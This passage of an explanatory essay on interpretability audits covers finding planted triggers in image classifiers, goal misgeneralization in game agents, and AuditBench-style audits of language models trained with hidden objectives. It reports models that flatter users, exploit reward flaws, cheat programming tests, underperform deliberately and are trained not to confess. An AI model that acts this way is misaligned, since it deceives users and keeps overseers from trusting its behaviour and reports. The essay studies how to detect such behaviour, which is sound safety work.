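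The test had 1,000 participants, with 100 for each of the nine methods and another 100 who saw the images from all nine. For each trigger, they had to pick the right one from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. No single method helped people choose correctly more than half the time on average. People who saw the images from all nine methods did best, but the difference between them and the group with the best single method was not statistically significant.

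The most successful methods included two that use an image generator to make patches with recognizable features, and SNAFUE, which looks for natural images with a similar effect on the network. Activation maximization of the output unit also did fairly well when the researchers used a small network to generate the image, but it was among the least successful methods when they described the image by its spatial frequencies, as in *Feature Visualization*. The way a search represents images can therefore affect whether people recognize a mode, even for the same unit.

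None of the methods helped people identify the style triggers. Several methods search for a patch, so they are poorly suited to finding a change that affects the whole image. Activation maximization also failed, although it can alter every pixel.

These results probably overstate how often people would find a trigger in practice. A few fork-like lines in a picture might be enough for someone to choose "fork" from a list of eight, but not to think of forks without the list. The participants also knew there was something to find.

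### Why examples and internal neurons helped less

If a planted patch makes a network give the label "bullfrog", but no photograph in the probe dataset contains the patch, a network without the planted response could have identical activations on all of those photographs. No ranking, clustering or other analysis of those activations could then tell the two networks apart.

This is why Casper and colleagues concentrated on methods that generate inputs. The argument is weaker for the natural objects, since an ordinary dataset may well contain photographs of forks. Searching it could reveal the response to forks, although photographs of real cicadas might take all the top ranks.

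Interpretability methods may fail to find a trigger even in examples that contain it. In a separate test, the researchers tested 16 attribution methods, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a decision, on images that contained a planted patch. Most of the methods struggled to locate the patch better than a simple edge detector.

Visualizing internal neurons was less helpful than visualizing the output unit. To choose the neurons, Casper and colleagues ran ordinary validation photographs through the network and doubled the activation of each neuron in the second-to-last layer in turn. They then visualized the ten neurons whose doubling most raised the target class's score. They give two likely reasons why this helped less. The network probably recognizes a trigger through a pattern across many neurons, so no single neuron shows it clearly. Visualizing several neurons also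 produces pictures of things unrelated to the trigger.

The selection procedure may have made the trigger even harder to find. If a neuron responds only to the planted patch, its activation on ordinary photographs is near zero, so doubling it has almost no effect. The procedure would skip this neuron and select ones that matter for the normal version of the class. Using ordinary photographs to select neurons could therefore hide the trigger, even though the visualizations did not use any photographs.

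### Telling an altered network from a normal one

An observer might be able to notice that something is wrong with a network without knowing the trigger. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tested this with 24 ResNet-50 networks that they or other researchers had trained in unusual ways. They compared these with 12 normal networks that differed only in their random training seed.

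They compared visualizations automatically, using a measure of how different two images look to people. A network's anomaly score for a given photograph is

A = (average distance from its visualization to those of the normal networks) / (average distance between the normal networks' visualizations).

If the first average is 0.6 and the second is 0.4, the score is 1.5. The researchers averaged the scores over 50 ordinary test photographs and counted a network as detected if its average was higher than every normal network's.

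Ten of the 24 networks had stark anomalies, and most of these were clearly less accurate on normal photographs. The other 14 behaved almost normally except on particular inputs. Of these, six had planted triggers, four had learned to use a label number printed on some of the training images, three were trained without a certain class, such as backpacks, and one was trained on photographs with blurred faces. Four of the five methods highlight important parts of a photograph. The fifth, caricatures, synthesizes an image that exaggerates a layer's response to the photograph.

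| Method | Stark anomalies detected (of 10) | Planted triggers (of 6) | Printed label number (of 4) | Missing class (of 3) | Blurred faces (of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 9 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Caricatures | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All the methods were good at detecting stark anomalies, which an ordinary accuracy test would usually have revealed. No method detected more than seven of the 14 subtle ones. Caricatures detected all six networks with planted triggers, even though none of the 50 photographs contained a trigger, so planting the trigger must have changed how these networks processed ordinary images. Detecting all six required averaging over seven layers, since caricatures from any single layer detected between zero and five.

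Detecting a change is much easier than finding its cause. In another test, Denain and Steinhardt mixed 40 normal images with 40 that produced unusual behaviour, and checked whether the second group had higher anomaly scores. For planted triggers, the four highlighting methods ranked the triggered image above the normal one in at least 94 percent of pairs. Caricatures from most of the seven layers did much worse, often no better than chance (50 percent), but those from the last layer usually did well.

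The highlighting methods could therefore be used to recognize a triggered image when one was available, but they were unreliable for detecting the altered network from ordinary photographs. Caricatures were better for detecting the altered network but usually worse for recognizing triggered images. Someone who suspected a trigger but had no example of it would still have to search for one.

Denain and Steinhardt designed both tests to be easy. Apart from the anomalies, the test networks differed only in their random seeds, so the anomalies stood out more than they would among real networks, which vary in other ways too. In three of the six networks with planted triggers, the trigger had affected 30 to 50 percent of the training data. They argue that failing these tests is therefore strong evidence against a method, while passing them proves little.

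### Later competitions

Casper and colleagues turned their set of triggers into a competition aimed at helping online participants identify the triggers. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes four of the entries and reports a new record, but concludes that helping people diagnose triggers reliably is still difficult.

The competition also included four secret triggers. *TextCAVs* (2024), the third-place entry, identified all four. It examines a classifier using concepts expressed in words, which makes the results easy to read. For an ordinary ImageNet network, the researchers used a language model to generate the list of concepts. Such a list could omit a trigger, for example because it is hard to name.

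All of these tests use image classifiers. Casper and colleagues call for similar work on language models. The methods would need to change, because a search can't alter a word slightly, as it can the colour of a pixel.

### Whether planted triggers resemble naturally learned modes

The main objection to these benchmarks is that a planted trigger may not resemble a mode that a network learns by itself. Grocery storefronts appear in many ordinary photographs, whereas a patch planted as a trigger for "bullfrog" has no connection with bullfrogs and appears in no ordinary photograph. A method could therefore fail to find the patch and still be good at finding storefronts.

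Casper and colleagues acknowledge that their 12 triggers do not cover every kind of feature that can cause a failure, and that it is unclear how much a poor result should count against a method. They point out that planting a trigger tends to create an unusually strong association, so planted triggers may be much easier to find than real faults. If so, a method that misses planted triggers would probably miss natural modes too.

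Whether this reply works depends on the method. A strong association should help activation maximization, because the search follows whatever raises the activation. A planted patch is harder to find with top-activating examples than most natural modes are, because it does not occur in the dataset. Failing to find a patch this way is therefore weak evidence that the method would miss a storefront.

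Planted and natural modes can also be similar. The source tag that Lapuschkin and colleagues found in horse photographs was as arbitrary as a planted trigger, and the classifier learned it though nobody intended it to. Learning a natural-object trigger is close to ordinary learning. Casper and colleagues compare the link between forks and cicadas to the link any ImageNet network learns between forks and food.

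In an interview with AI researcher Daniel Filan, Casper gives another reason to study triggers that no dataset contains. A model might behave well in every normal test and badly only in unusual situations, and a benchmark of only common facets would not show whether a method could find the bad behavior.

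## Auditing whether a model has learned the intended concept

Because a model may behave badly only in unusual situations, as in Casper's example, anyone who has to approve it for release needs to know whether it learned its goal concept (the property of the world that its developers want it to recognize or pursue) or only something that accompanied this property in training. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, an essay based on conversations with Olah, lists this kind of check as the most important way interpretability could make AI safer. Researchers would inspect a finished model and, if it had learned a dangerous substitute for the intended goal, discard it and train another. Olah's team at OpenAI practised with an "auditing game", in which one researcher altered a network and another tried to identify the change using only interpretability tools. For example, the altered network might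 label images containing both a dog and a cat as rifles.

An auditor who relies on top-activating examples or feature visualizations reasons roughly as follows:

1. The inputs that most activate the unit look like concept C.
2. Therefore, the unit detects C.
3. Therefore, a model whose choices depend on the unit pursues C.

A unit whose top-activating examples all show a concept C may also respond to other inputs that the examples missed, or it may respond to something else that happens to appear in all of them. Even if the unit does detect C, other parts of the model may determine how the model uses that information.

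### Cues that training never separates

Suppose that, in all the available data, C appears only together with a companion cue D. A unit with an activation of 10 when both are present and 0 when both are absent could work in any of these ways:

| The unit responds to | C and D | C alone | D alone | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Either one | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
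| Only both together | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The data contain only inputs with both cues or neither, so these four units have identical activations on all of them. One input with C alone and one with D alone would be enough to tell the units apart, but more data of the same type would not help.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) deliberately created this situation in a video game called CoinRun. They trained an agent with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that its actions earn more reward. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still moved skilfully to the right-hand end and usually ignored the coin. They call this goal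 misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, stress that a network can learn an unintended goal even when the reward is correct. Two versions of a network can score equally well in training but behave differently elsewhere, so the training score does not favor the intended one. When they repeated the CoinRun experiment, the agent earned almost as much reward with an invisible coin as with a visible one. It was apparently collecting coins only when it ran into them on its way to the end of the level.

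The auditor's inference can also be tested on the critic used to train the CoinRun agent. The critic's single output unit estimates how much reward is still to come, while the actor chooses the actions. In the training levels, the frames with the highest estimates would nearly all show the agent close to the coin, so an auditor might conclude that the critic's output detects the coin. Langosco and colleagues compared the output on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The output was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

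The label "close to the end wall" would be more accurate, but it still would not predict what the agent does. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent went through it in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, although the critic's estimate was typically highest just before it. The actor had learned to move right even though the critic had learned to value the wall. A critic guides the actor during training but does not choose its actions, so a correct description of what the critic values can still be wrong about the agent's goal.

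Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels. In Shah and colleagues' version, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough. Both groups already knew which cue to vary, but Shah and colleagues point out that many things stay constant throughout training without anyone thinking of them as cues. They imagine a scheduling assistant that learned, before the COVID-19 pandemic, to book restaurants for a user who liked meeting friends there. Its goal could be "arrange meetings in restaurants" instead of "arrange meetings where the user prefers", and its behavior before the pandemic would not reveal which.

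An auditor also has to guess which cues to test. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 percent of the time, so colour mattered more to it than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that some features influence an agent's later goals more than others. When agents trained on one goal and then on another, features that appeared only in the earlier goal still attracted them more than features that had appeared in neither. The tests should therefore include cues from earlier stages of training.

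### A channel that responds to both the cheese and the corner

The critic's output responded to the companion cue alone, but a unit can also respond to both the intended concept and its companion. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* describes such a unit in an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The agent, a mouse, learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in a five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes finds it and sometimes goes to the top right corner instead.

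Channel 121, in the network's last convolutional layer, seemed to indicate that the way to the cheese was up. The study tested this at "decision squares", where the routes to the cheese and the corner go in different directions. It collected 1,000 mazes of each type in which the channel's activations totaled more than 30.

| Location of the cheese | Up leads to the cheese | Up leads to the corner | Mouse goes up |
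|---|---|---|---|
| In the training area | 99.5% | 0.5% | 99.7% |
| Elsewhere | 39.1% | 60.9% | 95.1% |

In familiar mazes, a high activation meant that the cheese was up, but in unfamiliar ones it more often meant that the corner was up. The mouse went up in nearly all cases.

In this example, an auditor would have had to move the cheese farther away as well as separate the two cues. The cues were already separate at the decision squares in the training area, and there the channel followed the cheese almost perfectly. However, the decision squares in the familiar mazes were on average closer to both the cheese and the corner. The study did not control for this, so part of the contrast may be due to distance.

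The study also tested whether the channel affects what the mouse does. It used 1,000 smaller mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, so moving up seldom helped. With the channel set to zero, the mouse found the cheese in 52 percent of the mazes, up from 40 percent. The channel therefore pushes the mouse upward, sometimes away from the cheese. The mouse still failed in nearly half the mazes, so the channel is not the only cause of failure. Channel 73, for example, similarly pushes the mouse right.

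### Why a rare response mode can matter

Ignoring a response mode that accounts for one input in 10,000 could be reasonable for a classifier that receives ordinary inputs, but not for a system that searches for inputs with high activations.

Suppose an agent uses a unit to compare possible plans and picks the plan with the highest activation. Plans of the intended kind reach at most 10, but one plan in 10,000 triggers an unintended response mode and reaches 12. An auditor who looks at 100 random plans has about a 1 percent chance of seeing one of these unintended plans. An agent that compares 100,000 plans will almost certainly find and choose one, so the mode's rarity matters less as the agent gets better at searching.

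The unintended mode can matter even if its peak activation is lower. If an agent scores plans by activation minus effort, it will prefer an unintended plan with an activation of 8 and an effort of 1 to an intended plan with an activation of 10 and an effort of 5, because the scores are 7 and 5. A short list of top examples would leave out this kind of mode.

Shah and colleagues illustrate the danger of maximizing a wrongly learned score with an assistant that books flights for a user called Alice. Alice likes cheap flights, strongly dislikes stops and dislikes flying at night. Her true score for a flight is

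−(cost) − 5 × (stops) − 3 × (1 if at night, otherwise 0),

but the assistant has learned the score

(cost) − 5 × (stops) + 2 × (1 if at night, otherwise 0).

The first three flights in the table are from their example, and the last two are invented to show a later choice.

| Choice | Flight | True score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Cost 7, non-stop, night | −10 | 9 |
| Training | Cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
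| Training | Cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| Later | Cost 4, non-stop, day | −4 | 4 |
| Later | Cost 9, non-stop, night | −12 | 11 |

Both scores are highest for the same flight in training, so Alice's past choice can't reveal the mistake. Later, the assistant chooses an expensive night flight over a cheap daytime one. The more flights it can choose from, the more likely it is to find one that Alice would hate.

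An agent can also create the unfamiliar situation itself. In another of their experiments, an agent had to collect apples while avoiding monsters, and could pick up shields that destroyed any monster it ran into. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present, so shields were useful. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. A probe dataset recorded during training would have contained hardly any scenes without monsters.

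These arguments apply only if the unit's activation guides what the system does. The critic's output did not guide the agent's movement in CoinRun, where the agent walked away from the place to which the critic assigned the highest value. The arguments apply most directly to reward models, which are networks that score another model's outputs. The score is a unit's activation, and the other model is trained to produce outputs that increase it.

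### Classifiers that behave identically

Sometimes an auditor cannot tell from a classifier's answers whether it uses the intended concept or a cue that accompanies it. In the strictest version of this problem, the auditor has no inputs on which a classifier using the concept and one using the cue would disagree. In a milder version, the auditor has such inputs but does not know the correct answers. In both cases, the evidence has to come from inside the network.

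Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, argue that training with human feedback could create this problem. If an overseer's approval and desirable behaviour always coincide in training, they predict the reward equally well, so a model could learn to pursue either.

Researchers tested a possible solution on a simple case. Using Pythia-70M, a small language model, they trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label just as well as profession did. They kept a balanced set for testing, with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

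Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Find the sparse autoencoder features that contribute most to the classifier's accuracy on the training biographies.
2. Have a person inspect each feature and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same biographies without those features.

The researchers inspected 67 features and judged 55 irrelevant, mostly because they were related to gender. The table shows accuracy on the balanced set. A classifier that ignored gender would score about 50 percent in the gender column.

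| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removal and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

These figures also let us calculate the classifier's accuracy on people who did not fit the training pattern. Let a be its accuracy for male professors and female nurses, who fit the pattern, and m its accuracy for female professors and male nurses, who don't. The profession score is (a + m)/2. For people who don't fit the pattern, a wrong answer about profession is a right answer about gender, so the gender score is (a + 1 − m)/2. Solving the two equations shows that m was about 25 percent for the original classifier, 85 percent after removal and 91 percent after retraining. Over the same steps, a fell from 99 to 93 percent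 and then rose to 95, so the correction reduced accuracy only slightly for people who fit the pattern.

To check the human judgements, Marks and colleagues used the balanced set, which an auditor would not normally have, to identify the 55 features that contributed most to gender accuracy, and removed them. Profession accuracy was again 88.5 percent, so people selecting features by reading them did as well as a selection based on the balanced set's labels. The method did not work with neurons because hardly any were interpretable.

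The removal step alone worked less well on larger models. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, applied SHIFT to two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Removing features raised profession accuracy only from 70 to 73 percent in the smaller model and from 71 to 77 percent in the larger one. Retraining the classifiers after removal raised it to 94 and 96 percent. The models therefore contained the information about profession, but the original classifiers had not learned to use it well. Retraining depends on thorough removal, because gender still predicts profession in the training biographies and the classifier can learn to use any gender information that remains.

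### Reading a feature by its role

SHIFT relies on the kind of evidence that earlier sections questioned. Marks and colleagues interpreted each feature from the texts that activated it most and the words whose probabilities changed most when they removed the feature. The texts came from the Pile, a large general collection that presumably mentions female professors and male nurses. One could therefore object that they interpreted the features using inputs that separate gender from profession, even though they used no labels for those inputs.

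This probably made little difference in the experiment. A feature that is active on "she" and "her" would look related to gender even if the auditor had only the training biographies. But with only those biographies, the auditor could not rule out that the feature is active on "she" only when the word refers to a nurse, like the unit in the earlier table that responds only to both cues together. A single biography of a female professor would be enough to test this. The possibility is far-fetched for a pronoun, but its equivalent might be quite plausible for a subtler concept.

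A harder case is a model that answers factual questions. Its developers want it to report what is true, but it could learn to report what experts believe. These answers match on every question that experts can answer reliably, and the developers can grade only those questions. The features for "true" and "what experts believe" could then have the same top-activating examples. In that case, developers inspecting the features would find them as hard to tell apart as a model that reports the truth and one that reports expert belief.

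*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no method that trains an AI with feedback and depends only on its behaviour can guarantee that the AI will report its own beliefs, even if all the feedback is correct. For example, an AI that answers questions about the weather may be asked whether the sun was shining, which its developers cannot measure. It may learn to predict which answers the evaluators would accept instead of reporting what it believes. The theorem does not show how often an AI would learn to do this, and it leaves open whether internal evidence could reveal it.

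One could reply that an auditor should interpret a feature by its role in the network as well as by the inputs that activate it. Two features that respond most strongly to the same inputs may depend on different earlier features and affect different later ones. For example, a model may have a feature that represents how knowledgeable the questioner is. That feature could reasonably affect how the model words an answer, but it would be a warning sign if it changed which answer the model represents as correct.

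Some settings should make the difference easier to see. Suppose a model is meant to judge whether a vault is secure but has learned to predict what the security cameras will show. Its answer would always depend on its representation of the cameras, which would be much less necessary in the intended model. Current tools can more easily test for this dependence than determine whether a feature represents truth or expert belief.

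Marks and colleagues give some evidence that examining the roles of features can reveal differences that are not apparent from example texts. They automatically grouped texts for which Pythia-70M seemed to make the same kind of prediction. In one group, the next word was "to", and the texts appeared to involve a single mechanism, but tracing the features showed two. One feature promoted "to" after words that can take an infinitive, while another was active on the objects of verbs or prepositions.

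Reading features by their roles still depends partly on examples, because the auditor also uses examples to label the neighbouring features. A wrong label may be easier to notice if it doesn't fit with the others, but a whole set of labels could be wrong together if the same companion cue is missing from all the data. The features also leave out part of the network's activity. The autoencoders in this study left 1 to 15 percent of the variance in activations unexplained, and removing the unexplained part from the model's main pathway severely disrupted its performance. That part could contain some of what the auditor is looking for.

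### Audits of models with hidden objectives

Several exercises in 2025 and 2026 tested whether auditors could find an objective or behaviour that someone had deliberately trained into a language model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an early one, which Marks and others published in 2025. Three of the four teams found the model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in its reward. In another 2025 exercise, auditors could not tell from inputs and outputs alone which models were deliberately doing badly in tests.

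Such exercises are hard to repeat, because the auditors know the answer afterwards. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Half the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. They then trained all the models, by one of two methods, not to confess.

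The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses each time. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent and used no internal evidence. It had another model write many varied openings of text passages and let the audited model continue them.

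Internal evidence helped less, and how much it helped depended on the model's training. For models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. For models trained on conversations, the tools made almost no difference. When the training against confession was stricter, they lowered the agent's success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average. SAE features helped little overall.

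Tools that used internal evidence helped in some cases. Using conversation alone, the agent discovered one model's hostility to AI regulation in only one of 16 attempts. With SAE features, it succeeded in eight, because it saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government and asked the model about AI policy. With some tools that used no internal evidence, it succeeded in 15.

In other cases, the features identified the subject the model was representing but not what the model would do. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that gave the expected answers for the test cases. An SAE feature pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not discover the cheating.

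The choice of inputs probably limited the internal tools as well. Most of them analysed activations on 50 general questions. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else, and none of the internal tools helped the agent discover this behaviour. If the questions did not mention Anthropic, the features involved may never have been active. The agent usually discovered it when it had the audited model write users' messages, because some of the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic.

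These results may not apply to behaviours that models learn by themselves. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training on a narrow behaviour can leave unusually clear traces, which would make their models easier to audit. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that results can vary greatly with how researchers implant a behaviour, and that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with implanted behaviours also helps with natural ones. But the agent often used its tools poorly, so a more capable auditor might learn more from the same internal evidence.

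### What an audit report can responsibly state

An audit report should state which activations the auditor examined, because "the unit detects C" might be true only of the strongest ones. A random sample of all activations above a stated threshold supports a more precise claim. If 300 such inputs all show C, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that less than about 1 percent of the inputs above the threshold lack C. This figure applies only to the sampled dataset, and the apparent meaning of some neurons changes completely from one collection of text to another. The report should therefore give separate results for several datasets, including one that resembles the conditions in which people will use the model.

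The report should also list the companion cues the auditor considered, and give the unit's activation for C alone, for each cue alone, for C and each cue together, and for neither. It should say which of these combinations the auditor could not obtain, because an unintended goal could remain hidden there. The list of cues can never be complete, but publishing it lets other people suggest what is missing.

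To say anything about the model's goal, an auditor has to change the unit's activation and measure what the model does, especially on inputs where the intended concept and the other things the unit responds to call for different actions. The audit report should give the size of the effect and how much of the behaviour remains when the unit is off.

The same report should include tests of behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only if the observer sees everything relevant and can design new environments, and the agent pursues its goal optimally and generalizes perfectly. Real models do not meet these conditions, so auditors should limit claims about a model's goal to the situations they tested. Barez and colleagues recommend combining internal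 evidence with tests of behaviour, and cite calls for interpretability claims that others can reproduce and could prove wrong. An auditor can meet that standard by predicting how the model will behave on new inputs before running them.

The auditor also has to consider whether the evidence is trustworthy. A model's builder can make visualizations misleading, so pictures should not be the only evidence. Even without intending to mislead, developers who keep retraining a model until it passes an interpretability test may end up with one that still has the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues raise this concern about using interpretability to select models, and *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* quotes a similar warning from Olah and his co-authors. An audit report should therefore state whether the developers used the audit's interpretability tools during training.

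An auditor reporting on channel 121 could give separate results for the familiar and unfamiliar mazes, note that the channel pushes the mouse upward, and point out that the difference in distance was not controlled. If the auditor had only the mazes from the training area, they would probably have called the channel a cheese detector.
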